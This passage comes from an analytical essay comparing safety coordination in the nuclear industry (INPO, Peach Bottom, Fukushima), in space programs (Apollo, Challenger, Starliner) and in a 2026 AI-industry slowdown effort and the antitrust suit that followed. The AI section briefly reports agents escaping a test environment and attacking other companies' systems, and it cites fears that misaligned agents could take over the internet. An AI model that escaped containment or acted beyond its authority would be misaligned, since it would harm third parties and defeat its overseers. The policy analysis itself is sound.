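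INPO's members learn one another's grades from inspectors who know the work, which solves the problem of detecting cheating that Stigler saw in cartels. Members keep the grades secret from outsiders and do not share sensitive data on costs and power sales with one another, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The secrecy presumably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays for them.

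Poor grades are expensive as well as embarrassing. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, charges sites less if they do well in INPO's grades. Any utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none has left. Members also share the insurer's losses. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, the insurer can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, though it never has.

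INPO has no legal power to close a plant. It can complain to a company's board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. It has never needed to suspend a member. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, runs its own inspections and can order a shutdown. INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any defect that the law requires a utility to report.

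### Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation with the case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history of the case in a letter to the company's board. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note claiming that it raised no new substantive issues.

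According to Pate, INPO first warned Philadelphia Electric's leaders about declining standards in December 1984. A year later it gave their Peach Bottom plant a grade of 5. The Deepwater commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant ran for another fifteen months, and INPO raised its grade to 4 in late 1986. The NRC had warnings too. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (NRC, 1988) records that an inspector saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and that the agency fined the company several times.

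On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. Pate traced the tip to six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to improve discipline. They went to the NRC after failing to persuade managers to act. Records from the time support the view that their tip prompted the order, although the Deepwater commission credited INPO's concerns. The company's interview notes, which INPO saw only later, contained reports of rubber-band fights, video games and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Two sets of inspectors had visited for years without discovering how bad things were. Auditors of AI companies, including those under the White House accord of 2026, could miss as much if insiders have no safe way to reach them.

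INPO had more influence over what happened next. The company blamed the operators and sent the NRC a recovery plan that mostly kept its leadership in place. The NRC put the plan aside as inadequate. INPO told a committee of the board that the plan might get the plant permission to restart but would not last, and in September it graded the plant 5 again. When its inspectors reported their findings in October, the chief executive, James Everett, in effect asked why they were telling him about these problems when he had just reorganised.

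In a letter of January 1988, Pate argued that the company had made scapegoats of the operators while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked for copies to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. INPO normally shares such criticism only with the member, so sending it to others who could hurt the company was a serious escalation. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Another utility lent one of its senior nuclear managers to run the recovery. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March this manager joined the company permanently and Everett announced his retirement.

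The plant received permission to restart two years after the order. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, while the fine, the largest in the NRC's history, totaled $1.25 million. More than three years passed between INPO's first warning and the change of leadership, and the company dismissed the criticism for most of that time. INPO succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant. The NRC had no easy way to tell a board that it needed new executives, but Pate could do so as the representative of the company's peers.

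### Sharing the bill

The mutual insurer covers the owners' property. Harm to the public falls under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to cap what a company could owe after an accident, so that investors would build reactors. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out the terms as of July 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the pool pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across 95 reactors. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor, and the site's own $500 million bring the total to about $16.3 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress decides what to do.

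Suppose an accident does $8.1 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the remaining $7.6 billion at $80 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $800 million even if all ten were faultless. The owner of the failed plant would pay the same rate, so the pool does little to punish carelessness directly, but it gives every other owner a reason to object to carelessness before an accident.

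The pool has never had to pay. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima, whose cost the Japanese government puts at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), would exhaust the pool and leave the public to bear most of the loss.

A small group may watch its members more closely, but it also has fewer members to share the cost of an accident. Three AI developers that wanted a $15 billion pool would have to pledge $5 billion each. If a catastrophe bankrupted all three, none of them could pay its pledge.

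### Did the plants become safer?

American nuclear plants improved by the usual measures. In the early 1980s, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen by a factor of seven. INPO now aims, during the 2020s, to halve the number of events that could lead to serious ones. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says the industry has beaten its target every year.

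It is unclear how much of this is due to INPO. Every utility joined at the start, so there are no non-members to compare with. Over the same period, the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience and some troubled plants closed permanently.

These measures also count small failures, which are frequent, while the main fear is a rare, large one. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melting. If the true risk were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of no meltdowns over that period, and a fleet of 94 reactors would face about a 6 per cent chance of a meltdown every year. The risk is probably much lower, but the record alone is too short to establish that. In 2002, when the industry had had peer inspection for more than twenty years, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through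 the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry.

Economists have had more success studying whether competition makes plants less safe. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the plants that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. Any extra improvement at the sold plants can be attributed to the sale if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. She found that safety improved and output rose after the sales.

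The likely reason is that an idle reactor earns nothing. At a hypothetical price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut. A regulated utility could often pass much of that loss on to customers, but a company selling at market prices could not.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of such research. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. A benefit that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. But neither study found that competition made them more dangerous, and both groups of plants answered to INPO and the NRC throughout. Owners also have a commercial reason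 to avoid shutdowns, while market prices give them much less reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that may never come.

### What made it possible

INPO had 27 members in 2007, while in Fonseca and Normann's experiment even eight firms struggled to keep a price agreement. INPO's members probably found it easier to cooperate because they had less to gain by cheating. For INPO's first two decades, most utilities sold power at regulated prices in their own territories, so one that skimped on maintenance did not win its neighbour's customers. Even in an open market, a reactor that starts up a month early does not capture the whole market. This fits Hanaki and Masiliūnas's finding that incentives matter more than the number of firms.

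The nuclear utilities' shared reputation was equally important. An accident at one AI company might frighten the public away from all of them, but it might just as easily send that company's customers to a rival. Governments can spread the consequences more evenly by threatening to restrict every company after an accident at any one. Nuclear utilities already believed they faced such a threat in 1979.

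The NRC's power to close plants also backed up the industry's peer pressure, and every chief executive knew that it had closed Peach Bottom. The NRC was still far from a perfect regulator. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (POGO, 1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants. The Deepwater commission warned against self-policing without government oversight, citing a voluntary programme under which the American Securities and Exchange Commission left global investment banks to assess their own risks from 2004. The SEC's chairman abolished the programme as a failure during the financial crisis of 2008.

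Japan had most of these conditions before a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. About ten utilities ran its reactors, mostly as regional monopolies, and an accident at one could hurt the reputation of all. From 2005, they also had an institute that sent teams to inspect members' plants. But the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

In 2000 an engineer who had inspected Fukushima for General Electric told the government that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had concealed cracks. The regulator gave his name to Tokyo Electric and told it to inspect its own reactors, The New York Times reported in 2011. A similar tip at Peach Bottom had closed that plant within a week. Tokyo Electric's chairman and president resigned when the scandal became public in 2002, but the change of leadership was not enough to change the company. In 2008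 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand, and managers asked for more study instead of building defences.

A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the country's nuclear industry had captured its regulator. Peer inspectors are good at noticing a plant that falls below the common standard but less likely to notice that the standard is too low. Inspectors on loan from rival AI developers could have the same weakness.

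The American arrangement now faces start-ups that are designing small reactors, competing for investors and guarding their designs. INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that some of them will talk to it, but Place said it had little contact with others, many of them makers of the smallest reactors. The Department of Energy is authorising some new reactors itself under a pilot programme, and in January 2026 INPO had not decided what part it would play in that programme.

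## Space programs: two rivals, a single shuttle and paired suppliers

Unlike the nuclear utilities, which had little to gain by finishing first, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a great deal to gain in the 1960s from putting the first people on the Moon. The United States later moved nearly all its launches onto one vehicle, the Space Shuttle, and in 2014 it hired two companies to do the same job in parallel. Budgets and technology also changed, so comparing these periods gives only rough evidence, mostly about accidents and a little about conflict between states.

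### A race to the Moon

President Kennedy announced in May 1961 that Americans would land on the Moon by the end of the decade. Soviet leaders secretly set themselves the same goal in 1964. On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the capsule later known as Apollo 1 when a fire broke out. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and the hatch opened inwards. All three died before anyone could reach them.

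NASA had planned to launch the capsule on 21 February. The official review board found that the manufacturer, North American Aviation, had delivered it with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out, and that another 623 orders came after delivery. The director of the Apollo programme had complained to the company about delays and poor workmanship in December 1965, but Congress learned of this only after the fire. "We share the responsibility," the company's president told the U.S. Senate.

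Haste was only part of the cause. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, finds plenty of evidence for other causes, though one critic accused NASA of putting speed above safety. According to *Moonport*, another NASA history, the organisations in charge had not identified the rehearsal as hazardous, so they skipped the precautions required for a dangerous test. A summary published by NASA reports that a congressional committee blamed the agency's overconfidence on its long run of success with pure oxygen. An agency with no rival could have fallen into the same habit.

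The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 86 days after the Apollo 1 fire. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crewed missions, and Communist Party leaders wanted a success. All three uncrewed tests of the new ship had gone wrong. One capsule self-destructed during its descent, one rocket exploded on the launch pad, and one capsule landed with a hole in its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. Vladimir Komarov flew the next one. A solar panel jammed, so controllers cancelled the launch of a second ship that was supposed to meet him in orbit. On 24 April his main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. Engineers later found the same parachute fault in the second ship, which would have carried three people.

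The three failed tests make it hard to believe that the schedule played no part. They are firmer evidence than the popular story that officials suppressed a memorandum in which engineers had listed 203 faults. That story rests on one disputed account.

Each side knew enough to think that the race was close. NASA published its plans and budgets, so Soviet officials could follow Apollo in the newspapers. The Soviet Union denied until 1989 that it had tried to land on the Moon, so the Americans had to work out its plans from satellite photographs of launch sites. An American intelligence estimate of March 1967 put the most likely date for a Soviet landing in 1970 or 1971, and the earliest in the second half of 1969. In 1968 the Central Intelligence Agency warned that a Soviet crew might soon fly around the Moon. That warning, along with delays to the lunar lander, helped persuade NASA to send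 the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon that December, on a rocket that had suffered engine failures in its previous test. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also take more risks when they learn that they are nearly level.

Secrecy may also have done harm. In 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and Soviet officials hid his death until 1986. Knowing about it might not have saved the Apollo crew, though. The congressional committee pointed out that NASA and its contractor already had many documents on the danger of fire in pure oxygen and were still completely unprepared.

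Each country stopped crewed flights after its own accident, the United States for about 20 months and the Soviet Union for about 18. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still reports on NASA every year. Soviet engineers flew several more uncrewed missions before launching another cosmonaut.

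Neither country halted its program after the other's accident. The Apollo fire had few technical lessons for Soviet designers, whose capsules used ordinary air. But it was a clear warning about haste, and the Soviets launched anyway. This counts against the hope that a disaster at one AI company would make its rivals more cautious.

The space race gave each side a reason for caution that the four race models lack. In those models a disaster hits every competitor, whereas an accident in space mainly set back the side that caused it. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* (204 was the mission's number) treated a reliable capsule as a requirement for both safety and success. A fatal accident delayed a programme by a year and a half, which could lose it a close race to the Moon.

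### Offers to go together

Kennedy twice proposed a joint trip to the Moon. He raised it privately with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, and publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, when he asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition. Khrushchev did not accept. His son Sergei later said that in 1961 his father feared working together would show the Americans how few long-range missiles he had, but that by late 1963 his father was warming to the idea. If Sergei remembered correctly, the first offer failed because cooperation would have exposed a weakness, which was also why Soviet leaders resisted inspection under the Baruch plan. Ten days before his death, Kennedy told NASA to prepare proposals for cooperation. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

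The rivals found it easier to agree on what neither would do. On the day of the Apollo fire, they and dozens of other states signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids any country to claim the Moon as its territory. The weapons ban was a small concession, because missiles on the ground could already reach any target. The ban on territorial claims mattered more to the race because it limited how much the loser could lose. It lowered what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In their model, lower enmity makes teams more careful, but there is no sign that the ban slowed either side.

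Two lesser-known clauses are more relevant to AI. Governments must tell one another about any dangers to astronauts that they discover in space, and they must authorise and supervise what their own companies do there. A similar duty to report dangerous behaviour in AI systems would let rivals learn from one another's failures without revealing their plans.

The two rivals formed a real partnership only after the Moon race was over. An American and a Soviet capsule docked in orbit in July 1975, six years after the first Moon landing. Russia and the United States later built the International Space Station with other countries, and kept sharing it after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

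### One vehicle for nearly everything

The Shuttle first flew in 1981. NASA had promised it would make spaceflight cheap and routine, and in July 1982 President Reagan made it the main launcher for civilian and military payloads. The agency had stopped producing expendable rockets, which fly only once. It then tried to keep the Air Force from buying some as a backup, according to *What Next for NASA*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted private companies to launch satellites. By 1985 NASA had a near monopoly on American launches.

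On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. President Reagan appointed an outside commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. In 1967 NASA had instead persuaded President Johnson to let it investigate itself, according to a chapter the agency published.

A chapter of the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how the flight schedule came to exceed what NASA could support. One early plan called for a launch every week, and by 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990 to reduce the cost of each one. NASA flew nine in 1985, which already strained its staff and equipment, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. Its two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that, without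 the accident, NASA would soon have had to delay a launch because the crew was not ready.

Customers added to the strain by requesting changes. NASA usually agreed and never charged the penalties it could have imposed. One satellite owner's request for a later date disrupted the cargo plans of four flights. Some contractors at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another Shuttle less than five minutes before its planned launch.

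In a telephone conference the night before Challenger flew, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold could stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working. Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the conference.

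Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At 24 flights a year, the managers' figure implies one loss in about 4,000 years, while the actual rate implies a 30 per cent chance of a loss every year. In Gan's model, a lone AI laboratory that underestimates the danger twentyfold races as fast as two rivals. NASA's managers underestimated the Shuttle's danger more than a thousandfold, although their own engineers had a much better estimate.

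NASA faced some competition, since Europe's Ariane rocket was taking commercial satellites away from it, and Congress and the White House wanted prices that could match foreign ones. But most of the pressure came from reliance on the shuttle. The military, scientists and paying customers were all waiting for the same vehicle, so any delay held up everyone. The commission wrote that this reliance "created a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". It advised against depending on a single launcher again, in a recommendation that NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints. A single AI project under public control would probably face similar demands from governments.

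After the accident the Shuttle stayed on the ground for 32 months. A Titan rocket failed in April 1986 and a Delta rocket in May, so for some months the United States could launch almost nothing large. The Hubble Space Telescope was not launched until 1990, and the Galileo probe left for Jupiter more than three years late. But the Air Force had new expendable rockets on order because it had won its argument with NASA.

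In February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return, killing another seven people, and investigators again found that schedule pressure had played a part. This time Russia's Soyuz capsules could still reach the space station, so NASA grounded the Shuttle for two and a half years without having to abandon the station.

### Two companies, one customer

After NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it depended entirely on Soyuz to fly its astronauts, at up to $90 million a seat, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, a report by NASA's Office of Inspector General. In October 2018 a Soyuz rocket failed in flight. The crew survived, but more than seven weeks passed before anyone could travel to the International Space Station.

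By then NASA was paying for replacements. In 2014 it had awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing, for its Starliner capsule, and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, for Crew Dragon. NASA wanted two different systems in case one was late or grounded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). A second supplier also protected NASA's budget, because a failure by a sole supplier would have put the agency under enormous pressure to pay for a rescue, as The Planetary Society's *NASA Kicks Off a Private Space Race Between Boeing and SpaceX* (2014) pointed out. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Gives All-American Space Taxi Contracts to Boeing, SpaceX*, a third bidder lost partly because it planned to use the same rocket as Boeing, so one fault could have grounded both.

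NASA, not competition, set the safety standard. NASA's *10 More Things To Know About Commercial Crew Transportation* describes how the agency wrote the requirements and the companies chose their designs. Neither company could carry astronauts regularly until NASA had certified its vehicle, so a company could not win by skipping a requirement, as long as NASA checked.

SpaceX passed in 2020, three years later than planned. Boeing still has not passed, although many experts in 2014 thought its long experience made it the safer choice. NASA OIG's June 2026 audit, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, concludes that the agency was overconfident in Boeing because of that experience. If NASA had hired only one company, it might well have picked Boeing.

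Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024, on a test flight planned for eight to fourteen days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers revived four of them and it docked. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, leaked from seven of the eight manifolds (sets of pipes), according to SpaceQ (2026). After weeks of tests and argument, NASA sent Starliner home empty in September. It landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way back, and one more failure in the same direction of control would have killed anyone on board.

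SpaceX launched its next Dragon with two people instead of four, leaving room for Wilmore and Williams. They landed on 18 March 2025, 286 days after they set out. This backup had also been unavailable for about two weeks in July 2024, when an upper-stage failure grounded SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

NASA published its investigation in February 2026. Jared Isaacman, who had become the agency's head two months earlier, said the most troubling failure was in leadership, not hardware. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the investigators named three root causes. NASA had been too hands-off to understand the spacecraft, Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering, and the NASA office in charge had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful suppliers. Some staff said in interviews that they felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to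 prove it safe.

Schedule pressure had also returned. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported. NASA did not declare the flight a serious mishap until 21 months after it began, partly out of concern for Starliner's reputation, Isaacman wrote in a letter to staff quoted by EarthSky.

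Having two suppliers thus had opposite effects. Because Dragon was available, NASA could refuse to bring the crew home on Starliner, a decision that would have been much harder in 1986 or 2012. But NASA's wish to keep two suppliers also made it more willing to launch Starliner. Boeing had its own reasons to want the capsule flying, having lost more than $2 billion on its fixed-price contract.

NASA is still trying to restore its second option, Boeing's Starliner. The capsule may fly without a crew in December 2026 or January 2027, but astronauts will not board it until 2028, and the extra work will cost NASA $359 million, according to ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026). SpaceX plans to retire Dragon and Falcon 9 within a few years, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) gives this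 as a main reason NASA persists with Boeing. Both American cargo ships that supply the station also fly on Falcon 9, so a long grounding of that rocket would stop both crews and supplies.

### Which of these effects exist in AI

AI developers are clearly competing to be first, but the Moon race had a defined goal. After the United States reached it in 1969, the Soviet Union gradually dropped its landing programme and the United States cancelled its last planned landings. Nobody has defined what would count as winning in AI, so the pressure to compete may last much longer.

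The AI industry has no buyer like NASA. AI companies sell to millions of customers, none of whom can keep a model off the market by refusing to certify it. A government could take on that role by law, or more weakly by making its own purchases depend on safety tests. But oversight can fail even when the buyer has the power. NASA had a contractual right to some of Boeing's flight simulator data for Starliner, but it did not exercise that right and so never fully analysed the simulation failures. An AI evaluator with a right to inspect would need the staff and the will to use it.

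The three leading AI developers' models are close enough in ability that most customers could switch if a regulator suspended one of them. That removes an excuse for leaving a faulty model in service, whereas a government may find a monopoly too useful to stop. But the models are less independent than they look. If faults ground each of two systems for 10 per cent of the time, and the faults are independent, both are out of action 1 per cent of the time. If half of each system's downtime comes from a part they share, both are out about 5 per cent of the time. AI developers share chip suppliers and training methods, so they resemble two capsules on the same rocket more than NASA's paired suppliers.

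A backup supplier can also do no more than replace a lost service. Dragon could bring Wilmore and Williams home because they were still alive. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, another company's working model would not undo the harm.

The worst accidents in these programmes killed the crew and, rarely, people nearby. Investigators could then collect the wreckage and find the fault, so that the next crew could fly in a safer vehicle. Several of the most important improvements came only after people had died. An AI catastrophe might spread far beyond the company that caused it, and at worst leave nobody able to try again. It would also endanger people who had not volunteered, unlike astronauts such as Grissom, who said "We're in a risky business" a few weeks before the Apollo 1 fire.

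## The leading AI developers' attempt to slow down together in 2026

In July 2026 an accident at one AI company affected its rivals. OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI) had all publicly backed slower development. The superpowers had reacted differently to fatal space accidents in 1967, when neither stopped flying after the other's. By December the results were a voluntary accord that set no limit on the pace of development, an outline for legislation and an antitrust suit. The episode is mainly relevant to the risk of accidents, though many of the objections to slowing down concern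 power concentration and conflict with China.

### From a letter to an essay

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. According to the AI education company SmarterX, the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

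The signers wanted the means to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. OpenAI endorsed the letter but placed the need "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game like the one in which two developers both skip their safety tests.

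On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that in the Hugging Face break-in a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

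Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks this way. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. The rest of the plan depends most on the evaluators, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can keep to a slower pace only if each learns soon enough that the other has sped up.

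Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to the plaintiffs who later sued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed his company to the plan's first step, the evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On 14 September Altman added that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. None of these replies, as the plaintiffs quote them, contains a number, a date or a condition that would trigger a slowdown. On this evidence, the companies were like a cartel that had not yet agreed on a price, because they had set no limit that any of them could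 break.

### Why a slowdown resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds, including price-fixing and joint limits on output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) points out that a joint pause has the form of an output limit, since competitors agree not to develop and release products.

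Companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for an industry. But he thinks they might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale.

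The precedent is especially awkward because competition for customers causes most of the risk in Gan's race model. If speed no longer affected who won the commercial prize, the chance of catastrophe with three laboratories would fall from 75 per cent to 12 per cent. If the laboratories kept competing but each took full account of the danger from its own work, it would fall only to 33 per cent. The agreement that did the most for safety would therefore suppress the rivalry that antitrust law protects.

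The companies' legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing makes a company keep its word. A formal contract would bind them more firmly but might be illegal per se. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with one auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend legally, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. In general, the features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an unlawful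 agreement.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and seek an injunction and treble damages. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains their theory of harm. Antitrust plaintiffs normally claim that a price rose, but these plaintiffs claim that the price stayed the same while the product improved less than it would have under competition.

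Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and that by next summer competition would have made it worth $25 to a typical customer. If a slower pace makes it worth only $23, the customer loses $2 a month. Ten million such customers would lose $240 million in a year, or $720 million after trebling. The actual loss is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how fast the models would have improved without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs concede that no effect on products has shown up yet, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. Since then, first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking has changed hands twice, between late October and mid-November. Models released so soon were presumably well advanced by September, so this does not prove that nobody slowed down. But it gives subscribers little to complain about so far, and the public little sign of a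 slowdown.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs' case rests on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked e-mails or secret witnesses, and that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, which the plaintiffs treat as proof of intent.

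The plaintiffs' hardest task may be showing that there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals. Agreeing with an essay may not amount to accepting an offer, and OpenAI's one concrete commitment was about evaluators, not speed. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed.

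According to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four companies by 3 October, and none had answered. Answers were due in mid-October, and the judge has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. A decision on the merits is therefore unlikely before 2027.

### Whether safety needs an exemption

Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption drew criticism from people who doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and wanted safety talks to be structured differently until Washington has better leadership.

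There is a good case for suspicion, because companies can already do a lot together without limiting anyone's output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists a pause, but also joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work and common technical standards. Without a waiver, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement that year to share information. An exemption would therefore matter most for agreements to limit output, the form of cooperation most like a cartel.

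A waiver might not work. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow the federal government's decisions about whom to prosecute. Neither do private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would not have prevented their suit, but an exemption passed by Congress could have. Congress could also require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy.

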